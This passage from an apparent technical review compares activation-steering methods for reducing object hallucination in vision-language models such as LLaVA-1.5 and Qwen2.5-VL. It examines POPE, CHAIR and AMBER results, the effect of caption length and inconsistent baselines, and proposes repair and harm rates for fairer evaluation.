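On POPE's COCO questions, DMAS mainly made LLaVA-1.5 answer "yes" more often. The published scores imply that on the adversarial version, missed objects fell from about 409 to 230 while false "yes" answers rose from about 222 to 278. False "yes" answers also rose on the other two versions. The GQA results were better, with both kinds of error falling on the adversarial version, missed objects from about 313 to 209 and false "yes" answers from about 435 to 340. As with ICT, recall on COCO differed between the three versions (90.0%, 85.0% and 84.7%) even though they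 share the same "yes" questions, which suggests that DMAS was tuned separately for each version.

Gains on captions were smaller for newer models. CHAIR_S fell from 47.4% to 43.2% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 28.4% to 26.4% for InternVL3. LLaVA-1.5 also improved on tests that have little to do with hallucination. Its score on ViQuAE, a set of questions about named people, places and things, rose from 43.4% to 56.0%. A steering vector can't supply facts that the model never learned, so it may have helped the model retrieve facts or answer in the expected form. On MM-Vet, LLaVA-1.5 scored 38.9 without steering, 39.3 with DMAS and 33.4 with ICT.

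### Heads chosen on one task may not suit another

ICT and DMAS select heads using short answers and simple sentences, then apply them to long captions too. *Role-Break in Attention Heads* (2026) tested whether the attention patterns of individual heads predict hallucination. It found that the association between image attention and hallucination changed direction between POPE questions and COCO captions, so a head that predicts a correct answer on POPE may predict an error in a caption. Averaging the heads in each layer made the predictions worse, especially for captions, which supports working with individual heads.

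*Intervene-All-Paths* (2025) tries to avoid this problem by ranking heads separately for the image-to-text and text-to-text routes through the model. It selects them using images and questions that don't appear in its tests. It then multiplies the heads' outputs by a scaling factor instead of adding a vector. Scaling can strengthen or weaken the information a head extracts from the current image, so the edit depends on the input even though the choice of heads is fixed.

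Restricting the edit to a few heads may not preserve recall. *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026) edits only heads that its diagnosis links to hallucination, but still reports a tradeoff between precision and coverage.

### Token-level visual-sensitivity steering: choosing a strength for each word

The method in *Steer Where It Matters*, token-level visual-sensitivity steering (TLVS), starts from the observation that the image affects only some of the words in a caption. To measure this, the researchers had a model describe an image, then computed the probability of each word in the description with and without the image, keeping the preceding text the same:

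$$\Delta_t = \log p(y_t \mid \text{image, preceding text}) - \log p(y_t \mid \text{preceding text}).$$

If "bench" has a probability of 0.4 with the image and 0.1 without it, $\Delta_t$ is about 1.4. If removing the image lowers the probability of "a" from 0.90 to 0.88, $\Delta_t$ is about 0.02. Most tokens had values near zero, and a small share accounted for much of the total effect. Some steering methods average the difference between runs with and without an image over all tokens, which mixes a few informative tokens with many uninformative ones.

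TLVS builds its vectors from the 5% of tokens with the largest $|\Delta_t|$ and the 5% with the smallest, subtracting the average hidden state of the second group from that of the first. For LLaVA-1.5, the image changes the probability of every token in the first group at least tenfold. The two groups probably also differ in grammar, since nouns and colours depend on the image more than articles and prepositions do. Part of the vector's effect may therefore be to make the model write more concrete words.

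TLVS then trains the vectors on RLHF-V, a dataset in which people corrected the hallucinated parts of model answers. The LVLM's weights stay fixed. Training makes the corrected answers more probable, with penalties for changing the model's other predictions too much and for moving the vectors far from their starting values. LLaVA-1.5 has one vector of 4,096 numbers at each of 30 layers, so this step adjusts only about 123,000 numbers. The corrections give TLVS human supervision that ICT and DMAS lack.

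During generation, the next word isn't known yet, so TLVS compares the whole distribution over possible next words with and without the image:

$$V_t = \sum_w p_{\text{image}}(w)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{image}}(w)}{p_{\text{none}}(w)}.$$

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the image makes no difference. With the published settings, the steering strength is

$$\alpha_t = \frac{1.5}{1+e^{-(z_t-2.25)}}, \qquad z_t = \frac{V_t - 0.0913}{0.293}.$$

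The strength is about 0.14 at an average word, where $V_t$ is around 0.09, and about 1.05 at a word with $V_t = 1$. A cap lowers the strength when the model already assigns a high probability to one next word.

This rule could fail on errors caused by a language prior. If the model would write "chair" after "table" with or without the image, $V_t$ may be small, and TLVS would then barely steer. On average, however, hallucinated objects received stronger steering than correctly named ones, and both received more than other words. So the image was influencing the model's predictions at many of the hallucinated words, which fits the evidence that misleading image features cause some of the errors.

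TLVS improved most scores for both models tested (all in percent):

| Test | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| CHAIR_S | 46.0 → 31.2 | 24.0 → 12.0 |
| CHAIR_I | 12.8 → 9.7 | 7.0 → 5.2 |
| Recall in captions | 78.9 → 82.2 | 86.7 → 83.9 |
| AMBER Hal | 36.4 → 19.7 | 29.0 → 16.7 |
| AMBER Cover | 50.3 → 51.8 | 51.6 → 51.2 |
| POPE accuracy | 85.1 → 89.8 | 86.9 → 87.3 |

These caption results are strong because coverage hardly fell. The comparison with other methods is less reliable because the paper takes VTI's CHAIR_S for LLaVA-1.5, 35.8%, from VTI's own paper, where the unsteered model scored 51.0%. Each method lowered CHAIR_S by about 15 points from its own baseline.

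Direct preference optimisation on RLHF-V is a more useful comparison. It lowered Qwen2.5-VL's CHAIR_S to 13.4%, almost as far as TLVS did, but caption recall dropped to 62.7%. For LLaVA-1.5, it lowered CHAIR_S only to 43.2%.

### What triggers each edit and what it costs

| | ICT | DMAS | TLVS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes with the input | Nothing | The truthfulness vector, with the wording of the question | The strength, with the image's effect on each next word |
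| Where it steers | Selected heads | Selected heads | All layers except the first and last |
| Data | 1,500 POPE questions, noisy images and an object detector | Questions with correct and wrong answers, noisy images and an object detector | Human-corrected answers |
| Generation time | About 3% longer for 80 tokens | Slightly longer | About twice as long |

DMAS needs little data. When it used only a quarter of its questions, LLaVA-1.5's total MME score fell by only five points. TLVS runs the model twice for every token, as contrastive decoding does. This took 64 milliseconds per token instead of 31, so TLVS lacks steering's usual speed advantage.

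### Does adapting to the input help?

To test whether choosing a vector for each question helps DMAS, Yin and colleagues compared it on MME with a version that combined the truthfulness vectors into one fixed vector. Choosing by question did better on all four subtasks for both LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL, and the fixed vector made Qwen-VL worse at questions about position. MME is a sensible place to look for a benefit because it mixes several kinds of question. But averaging vectors that point in different directions also produces a shorter vector. Four perpendicular vectors of length 1, for example, have an average of length 0.5. The fixed version may therefore have done worse because it steered too weakly. The researchers don't say whether they adjusted its strength.

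Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Steer*, made a more direct comparison. For each POPE question, they ran LLaVA-1.5 with the correct answer and with the wrong one, and subtracted the hidden states at layer 14. A small network then learned to predict this difference from the model's state just before it answers. The table gives accuracy in percent when they steered with a random vector, the average of all the differences, or the predicted difference:

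| Version | Unsteered | Random | Average | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 84.1 | 83.7 | 83.5 | 87.7 |
| Popular | 80.2 | 80.1 | 78.4 | 83.8 |
| Adversarial | 77.0 | 71.2 | 76.2 | 79.2 |

Steering with the average vector did worse than no steering, while the predicted vector helped on every version of POPE. Parekh and colleagues think the average failed because the questions involve a variety of objects. A simpler explanation is that the differences cancel when averaged. If $d$ is the state for "yes" minus the state for "no", then the correct answer's state minus the incorrect answer's is $d$ when the correct answer is "yes" and $-d$ when it is "no". POPE has equal numbers of both, so the average is close to zero apart from other variation.

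To predict $d$ or $-d$, the network has to work out whether the answer is "yes" or "no", and it trained on 70% of the POPE questions with their correct answers. Steering then pushes the model towards the network's answer. The result confirms that the hidden state contains information the model doesn't fully use, as the probes for masked dogs suggested, but the method is closer to training a classifier for POPE than to a general correction. On captions, which have no single right answer to predict, CHAIR_S fell only from 52.8% to 51.8% (the published table appears to swap the two CHAIR columns).

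The TLVS ablation gives the best evidence that adaptation itself matters, because it uses the same trained vectors with a fixed strength and with a varying one (all in percent):

| Model | Vectors and strength | POPE accuracy | AMBER Hal | AMBER Cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Unsteered | 85.1 | 36.4 | 50.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Untrained, fixed | 86.8 | 35.9 | 45.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Trained, fixed | 88.7 | 28.1 | 44.5 |
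| LLaVA-1.5 | Trained, varying | 89.8 | 19.7 | 51.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Unsteered | 86.9 | 29.0 | 51.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Untrained, fixed | 86.8 | 26.8 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Trained, fixed | 87.0 | 20.0 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Trained, varying | 87.3 | 16.7 | 51.2 |

Varying the strength contributed only about one point of LLaVA-1.5's 4.7-point gain on POPE. It had a much larger effect on AMBER, where it lowered Hal by a further 8.4 points and restored the coverage that fixed steering had lost. For Qwen2.5-VL, training the vectors reduced Hal more than varying the strength did, but varying the strength again recovered most of the lost coverage.

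A weaker fixed strength would probably have restored some coverage too, but usually with more hallucinations. The improvement in both scores is therefore good evidence for adaptation, unless the fixed strength was far too high. The paper doesn't report a sweep of fixed strengths that would rule this out. Another useful control would apply the same varying strengths in shuffled order. If that worked equally well, the benefit would come from steering most words gently rather than from finding the words where the image matters.

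## What the reported gains do and do not show

In the TLVS tests, steering LLaVA-1.5 with a fixed strength lowered hallucination but also made the model describe less of the image. Caption length may explain part of such reductions. A shorter caption has fewer chances to mention an absent object, and it leaves out the later text, where hallucinations are most common.

### When steering makes captions end sooner

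*Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* examines this problem in LLaVA-1.5. To find out why captions get shorter as VTI's strength increases, the paper's researchers compared the score of the end-of-sequence token (EOS) with the scores of its rivals. If $z_t(y)$ is the score of token $y$ at step $t$, the end-token margin is

$$\text{margin}_t = \max_{y \neq \text{EOS}} z_t(y) - z_t(\text{EOS}).$$

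Under greedy decoding, the caption ends at the first step where the end token scores higher than every other token. Suppose the model has just finished a sentence, and the best next word scores 12 and the end token 11. The caption continues. If steering raises the end token's score by 2 and leaves the other scores unchanged, the end token scores 13 and the caption stops. In the middle of a sentence, where the best next word might lead by 15, the same change would not end the caption.

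The researchers, who developed MESA, gave the steered and unsteered models the same text to compare margins at the same steps. VTI lowered the margin throughout the caption. The researchers also tested VTI and Nullu, which removes a subspace from the model's weights, on 1,000 COCO images with greedy decoding.

| Method | CHAIR_S (%) | CHAIR_I (%) | Recall (%) | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
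| Unsteered | 48.8 | 13.4 | 77.7 | 98.7 |
| VTI | 40.7 | 12.0 | 75.1 | 80.3 |
| Nullu | 44.8 | 13.0 | 75.1 | 97.8 |
| MESA | 31.0 | 8.6 | 75.8 | 93.5 |

A rough calculation suggests that shorter captions could account for most of VTI's reduction in CHAIR_S. Suppose errors occur independently and at a constant rate along a caption. If 48.8% of unsteered captions contain at least one error, the average is $-\ln(1-0.488)$, or about 0.67 errors per caption. VTI's captions are 19% shorter. Cutting unsteered captions by the same proportion would leave about 0.545 errors in each, giving a CHAIR_S of $1-e^{-0.545}$, or 42%. VTI's score is only slightly lower, at 40.7%. Real errors cluster towards the end of captions, so cutting off the end should reduce CHAIR_S even more than this calculation suggests.

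By the same calculation, about 4.7 points of VTI's 7.3-point improvement on Qwen-VL come from shorter captions. But length can't explain the result in the original VTI paper, where CHAIR_S fell by 15 points and captions became only 8% shorter. The two papers may have used different steering strengths. Shortening the unsteered captions to the length of the steered ones and scoring them again would show how much of the improvement in each paper comes from length.

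Nullu barely changed the length of the captions, but it made common words less frequent and rare words more frequent. The researchers consider this a risk, because rarer words may be more specific than the image justifies. It could also affect the measurement, because CHAIR may miss an invented object with an unusual name. Nullu's four-point improvement is small enough to be noise. If the two sets of captions came from different images, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.4 to 8.4 points.

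Long captions can also produce misleading scores if they repeat themselves, because CHAIR_I counts every mention of an object, including repeats. A caption with ten object mentions, one of them false, has a CHAIR_I of 10%. If the model then mentions a real object forty more times, the score falls to 2% even though the false object remains. Wu and colleagues, who developed CAS, found this kind of repetition in a caption from PAI, the method that boosts attention to the image. The photograph shows a pair of scissors, and the caption keeps repeating that the scissors are on a table and that the handle is visible.

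### MESA: keeping the rest of the behaviour fixed

The MESA researchers argue that random noise or masking changes many things about a model at once, so a vector built from such changes will also affect length and word choice. MESA instead trains a disturbance that should bring out hallucination and leave everything else alone:

1. Run the model on an image and on versions degraded by noise, masking, blurring or shuffling, and once without an image. Save the scores for the first token of each answer.
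2. Train a small network that makes a limited change to each image token. The LVLM's own weights stay fixed.
3. Record how this change alters the hidden states at each layer, and use principal component analysis to find one main direction per layer.
4. Add these directions at every layer while the model writes, pointing away from the disturbed states.

The training in the second step minimises two terms:

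$$\sum_k w_k\, D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(P_{\text{ind}} \,\|\, P_{\text{hall}}^{(k)}\right) + D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(P_{\text{ind}} \,\|\, P_{\text{orig}}\right).$$

Here $P_{\text{ind}}$ is the distribution over next tokens with the trained disturbance, $P_{\text{hall}}^{(k)}$ is the distribution with the $k$-th degraded input, and $P_{\text{orig}}$ is the distribution with the clean image. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which TLVS uses to measure how much two distributions differ. The first term covers the 50 most probable tokens and makes the disturbed model respond as if the image were barely visible. The second term leaves out the top five tokens and keeps the rest of the distribution close to $P_{\text{orig}}$.

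The results on captions are good. MESA lowered CHAIR_S by 17.8 points while making captions only 5% shorter, and by the length calculation, the shortening accounts for less than two of those points. The end-token margin stayed close to that of the unsteered model. On AMBER, MESA lowered Hal from 36.4% to 27.4% and Cover only from 50.9% to 50.4%. VTI reached almost the same Hal, 28.1%, but its Cover fell to 47.6%. MESA also lowered CHAIR_S by 11 to 16 points under five kinds of sampling.

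It is less clear that MESA works for the reason its developers give. When they trained the disturbance with only the second term, which is meant to keep the model behaving normally, the resulting vectors lowered CHAIR_S to 41.6%. With only the first term, which is supposed to bring out hallucination, CHAIR_S was 46.4%. If the first term supplied the hallucination signal and the second merely protected other behaviour, the first term alone should have given the lower CHAIR_S. The training also uses only the first token of an answer, so nothing in it directly controls how a caption ends. A test with random directions of the same length would help, as it would for VTI, but the MESA paper doesn't include one.

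### Fewer false "yes" answers, more missed objects

On POPE, answering "no" more often is the equivalent of writing shorter captions. Readers can often work out from published accuracy and F1 scores how a method shifted the answers, but few papers print the counts. *CAST* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2026) prints them for LLaVA-1.5.

CAST is based on the observation that about 66% of LLaVA-1.5's attention heads attend more to the image when a user asks for a caption than when the user asks another kind of question. Li and colleagues paired each of 1,000 ordinary questions about images with a request for a caption. They trained a classifier on each head's output to distinguish the two kinds of request, and kept the 100 heads with the most accurate classifiers. CAST adds to each of these heads the average difference between its outputs for the two kinds of request, so that the model processes a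 yes/no question more like a request for a caption.

| Version of POPE | Objects missed | False "yes" answers | Accuracy from these counts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 160 → 210 | 197 → 83 | 88.1 → 90.2 |
| Popular | 140 → 223 | 274 → 120 | 86.2 → 88.6 |

On the popular version, CAST removed 154 false "yes" answers but made the model miss 83 more objects. This reduced the model's bias towards "yes", as Li and colleagues say, but left it with a slight bias towards "no". The model answered "yes" to 54.5% of the questions without steering and 46.6% with it, where the correct share is 50%.

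A shift towards "no" explains at most part of CAST's gain. Under the threshold model of yes/no decisions, applied above to Nullu and REVIS, the unsteered LLaVA-1.5 could have reached about 86.7% on the popular version just by answering "yes" less readily, while CAST reached 88.6%. On the random version, the unsteered model was already close to its best threshold, and CAST still gained two points. These counts are therefore evidence that CAST made the model somewhat better at telling present objects from absent ones.

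Whether a user would benefit depends on how many of their questions are about objects that are in the image. CAST lowered the rate of false "yes" answers by 10.3 percentage points but raised the rate of missed objects by 5.5 points. Accuracy on POPE rose because it asks equally often about present and absent objects. If the same changes held elsewhere, CAST would reduce accuracy when more than about 65% of the questions were about present objects.

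### The same method against different baselines

The accuracy figures in the table above don't match the main results in the CAST paper, where LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on the popular version rises from 81.9% to 88.3%, a gain of 6.4 points instead of 2.4. The steered scores nearly agree, so almost all of the difference comes from the unsteered model. In the main results, the unsteered model samples each answer from its output probabilities. The paper doesn't state which decoding method produced the counts.

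VTI shows how much depends on the baseline. Four papers report average POPE accuracy for LLaVA-1.5 with and without it:

| Paper | Unsteered (%) | VTI (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VTI | 79.8 | 86.5 | +6.7 |
| CAST | 81.4 | 86.5 | +5.1 |
| MESA | 81.4 | 85.8 | +4.4 |
| REVIS | 85.6 | 84.9 | −0.7 |

VTI's score varies by less than two points across the papers, but the unsteered score varies by almost six. A reader of the first paper would conclude that VTI is a large improvement, while a reader of the last would conclude that it does slight harm.

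Decoding probably explains much of this, since greedy decoding alone added 3.5 points in the VISTA tests. The VISTA, ASD and CAS papers all report greedy baselines of about 85%, close to the one in the REVIS paper. The MESA paper also used greedy decoding for everything except the contrastive methods, so its 81.4% baseline is unexpectedly low. One of the three accuracies averaged in that figure looks like a mistake. The paper lists 85.5% for the random version, but the precision and recall in the same row imply about 88.5%. Correcting it would raise the average to only about 82.4%.

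Contrastive decoding has the same problem. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding* attributes its gains in free-form text to a rule that brings sampling closer to greedy decoding, and POPE results fit a similar explanation. In the CAST paper, visual contrastive decoding averages 84.7% for LLaVA-1.5, 3.3 points above a baseline that uses sampling. Wu and colleagues used greedy decoding for all methods, and there it averages 84.4%, 0.8 points below the baseline. It also did worse than plain greedy decoding for the other three models they tested. Papers on steering should therefore report how much of a gain remains when both the steered and unsteered models use greedy decoding.

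Some of the scores reported for rival methods are also copied. The CAST and MESA papers list the same three accuracies, to the second decimal, for visual contrastive decoding on COCO, although their baselines differ on every version. At least one of the papers must have taken the numbers from elsewhere, and a copied score doesn't show how a rival method would do with the same software, prompt and decoding.

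Caption scores vary even more between papers. Qwen-VL's chat version has a CHAIR_S of 2.8% in the CAST paper, where its captions have an average length of about five. Qwen-VL has a CHAIR_S of 38.7% in the MESA paper, with an average length of 82, and 50.8% in the CAS paper. Wu and colleagues noticed that Qwen-VL wrote shorter captions than their other models and changed its prompt to make the lengths similar. CAST's reduction from 2.8% to 1.0% is large in relative terms, but the short captions in that paper contain few objects to get wrong.

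Running a method again can also show that it helps on one benchmark and not on others. Wu and colleagues reran SSL, which steers with one sparse autoencoder feature for the image and another for the text. For LLaVA-1.5:

| Measure | Unsteered | SSL |
|---|---|---|
| CHAIR_S (%) | 57.6 | 44.8 |
| F1 for objects mentioned in captions (%) | 75.2 | 74.1 |
| Repeated six-token sequences, per thousand | 1.7 | 7.6 |
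| AMBER Hal (%) | 31.1 | 31.6 |
| AMBER Cover (%) | 49.4 | 44.2 |
| Average POPE accuracy (%) | 85.2 | 84.9 |

CHAIR_S fell by more than the eight points reported in SSL's own paper, so the rerun reproduced the main result. But the captions became more repetitive, and on AMBER the model described less of each image and still made as many errors. POPE accuracy barely changed. For InstructBLIP, SSL raised average F1 on POPE by about 1.5 points in the rerun, whereas the original paper reported a slight fall.

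### Tuning and testing on the same images

Most steering methods have at least two settings, such as the strength and the layers or heads. If researchers try many combinations on the test itself and report the best one, part of its score will be luck. Suppose ten combinations all have a true CHAIR_S of 45%, and each is tested on a different sample of 500 images. The lowest of the ten scores would average about 41.6%, an apparent gain of more than three points just from picking the best score. Using the same images for every combination makes this effect smaller but doesn't remove it.

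Li and colleagues chose CAST's strength and number of heads from a grid of 36 combinations tested on the adversarial version of POPE, and they report the best score, 84.27%, as their result for that version. This choice doesn't seem to have inflated the result much, since several neighbouring combinations score above 83.8%. The same settings also worked on captions, with a CHAIR_S of 34.6%, close to the 34.3% from the best combination for that test.

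Settings don't always transfer so well between tasks. Wu and colleagues avoided tuning on their test images by choosing settings on other COCO images, but they needed different values for captions and for yes/no questions. For LLaVA-1.5, one of the two CAS vectors has a strength of −2 for captions and +2 for the yes/no questions in POPE. The negative value is meant to favour common knowledge over the image, and the positive value to do the reverse. A chatbot receives both kinds of request, so its developers would have to detect which kind had arrived or accept worse results on one of them. VTI and VISTA also used very different strengths for the two tasks.

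Testing on separate COCO images does not show that a method works on other datasets. Several methods also build their vectors from COCO captions, so a vector could reflect patterns specific to that dataset, such as which objects its annotators tend to name. AMBER is a partial check, since many of its photographs come from elsewhere. CAS and MESA reduced hallucination on AMBER, but SSL did not. CAST provides some evidence of wider transfer. It raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on questions about medical images from 54.2% to 58.2%, although general medical questions do not test object hallucination.

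### How much rests on LLaVA-1.5

Nearly all papers on steering test LLaVA-1.5, which makes their results easier to compare. But the model dates from 2023 and hallucinates far more than later models, so it leaves more room for improvement. The table compares CHAIR_S, in percent, for LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL in five papers that tested both. Qwen2.5-VL is newer but no longer recent.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5 | Relative drop | Qwen2.5-VL | Relative drop |
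|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVIS | 54 → 30 | 44% | 31 → 25 | 19% |
| DMAS | 51.0 → 30.8 | 40% | 47.4 → 43.2 | 9% |
| CAST | 52.8 → 34.6 | 34% | 37.2 → 32.6 | 12% |
| TLVS | 46.0 → 31.2 | 32% | 24.0 → 12.0 | 50% |
| Projection of image tokens | 52.8 → 45.6 | 14% | 35.2 → 29.8 | 15% |

For REVIS, DMAS and CAST, the relative drop for the newer model is less than half as large as for the older one. A likely reason is that researchers developed these methods on LLaVA-1.5 and tuned them to its errors. The newer model's lower starting point can't explain the difference, because a method that removed the same share of faulty captions from both models would have the same relative drop in both columns. TLVS is the clear exception and the only one of the five methods that trains its vectors on human corrections.

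Qwen2.5-VL's unsteered score ranges from 24.0% to 47.4% in these papers, a spread about twice as large as the biggest improvement on that model. Differences in prompts and caption lengths could explain the spread. Figures for different methods can't be compared directly unless they were measured with the same setup.

Some studies test only models from 2023, so they offer no evidence on newer ones. The MESA paper tests LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL, and the CAS paper adds Shikra and InstructBLIP. Wu and colleagues also note that they tested only models with about seven billion parameters, and that the best layers for steering may differ in larger ones.

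### A fairer test

A fair comparison should at least use the same model, prompt, images and greedy decoding with and without steering. For captions, Huang recommends reporting length and correctly described content alongside CHAIR. Researchers could also run each method at several strengths, plot CHAIR_S against recall (the share of objects found), and compare hallucination rates at equal recall. A method that only makes the model more cautious would then do no better than an unsteered model whose captions are cut short.

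For yes/no questions, Huang asks for precision, recall, F1 and the share of "yes" answers. All of these can be calculated from the four counts, which take no more space to report. Researchers can also test for a general shift without the assumptions of the threshold model. Since they have the model's scores for "yes" and "no", they can choose a constant on separate questions, add it to the "no" score, and measure how much accuracy improves. Steering should do better than this adjustment, which uses no information about the image.

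Even full counts don't show what happened to individual answers. Huang proposes two rates for this. Let $n_{01}$ be the number of answers that are wrong without the edit and right with it, $n_{10}$ the number that change from right to wrong, and $n_{00}$ and $n_{11}$ the numbers that stay wrong or stay right. Then

$$\text{repair rate} = \frac{n_{01}}{n_{00}+n_{01}}, \qquad \text{harm rate} = \frac{n_{10}}{n_{10}+n_{11}}.$$

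The change in accuracy is $(n_{01}-n_{10})/N$, where $N$ is the number of questions. Huang suggests using the rates in an experiment that nobody had run when the review appeared. The experiment would select cases where the hidden states move away from a reference in the middle layers, and check whether an edit also damages answers that the model would have got right without it. But the rates apply to any comparison in which both models answer the same questions.

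In CAST's counts for the popular version of POPE, for example, LLaVA-1.5 without steering gave 414 wrong answers and 2,586 right ones. With steering, false "yes" answers fell from 274 to 120, so CAST must have repaired at least 154 answers. Missed objects rose from 140 to 223, so it must have harmed at least 83. The true numbers could be much higher, because a repair and a new error of the same kind cancel out in the totals. Both columns below fit the published counts, but the numbers in the second are invented.

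| | Fewest possible changes | Many changes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers repaired | 154 | 300 |
| Right answers harmed | 83 | 229 |
| Repair rate | 37% | 72% |
| Harm rate | 3.2% | 8.9% |
| Gain in accuracy | 2.4 points | 2.4 points |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.4 to 3.4 points | 0.9 to 3.9 points |

Both versions improve accuracy by the same amount, but a developer might accept the first and reject the second because it makes nearly one in eleven correct answers wrong. The confidence interval also depends on these numbers, because the standard error of the gain is approximately $\sqrt{n_{01}+n_{10}}/N$. The intervals in the table are calculated as if all 3,000 questions were independent, but POPE has six questions about each image. Resampling whole images would be better and would probably give somewhat wider intervals.

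Caption tests need more images than most papers use. REVIS's main caption result, for example, comes from 100 images. When CHAIR_S is around 45%, researchers would need about 2,100 images per method to measure a difference to within three percentage points, if the samples were independent. Comparing captions of the same images reduces that number, but researchers can't calculate the reduction without counting the captions that were repaired and those that were harmed.

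The two rates could also apply to the objects in a caption, with each false object that disappears counted as a repair and each real one as a harm. Che and colleagues came close to this with EAZY, which removed 74% of false objects from captions and about 10% of real ones. Because captions mention far more real objects than false ones, a method with a low harm rate can still remove more real objects than false ones. In a set of captions with 900 real objects and 100 false ones, EAZY's rates would mean removing 74 false objects and 90 real ones.
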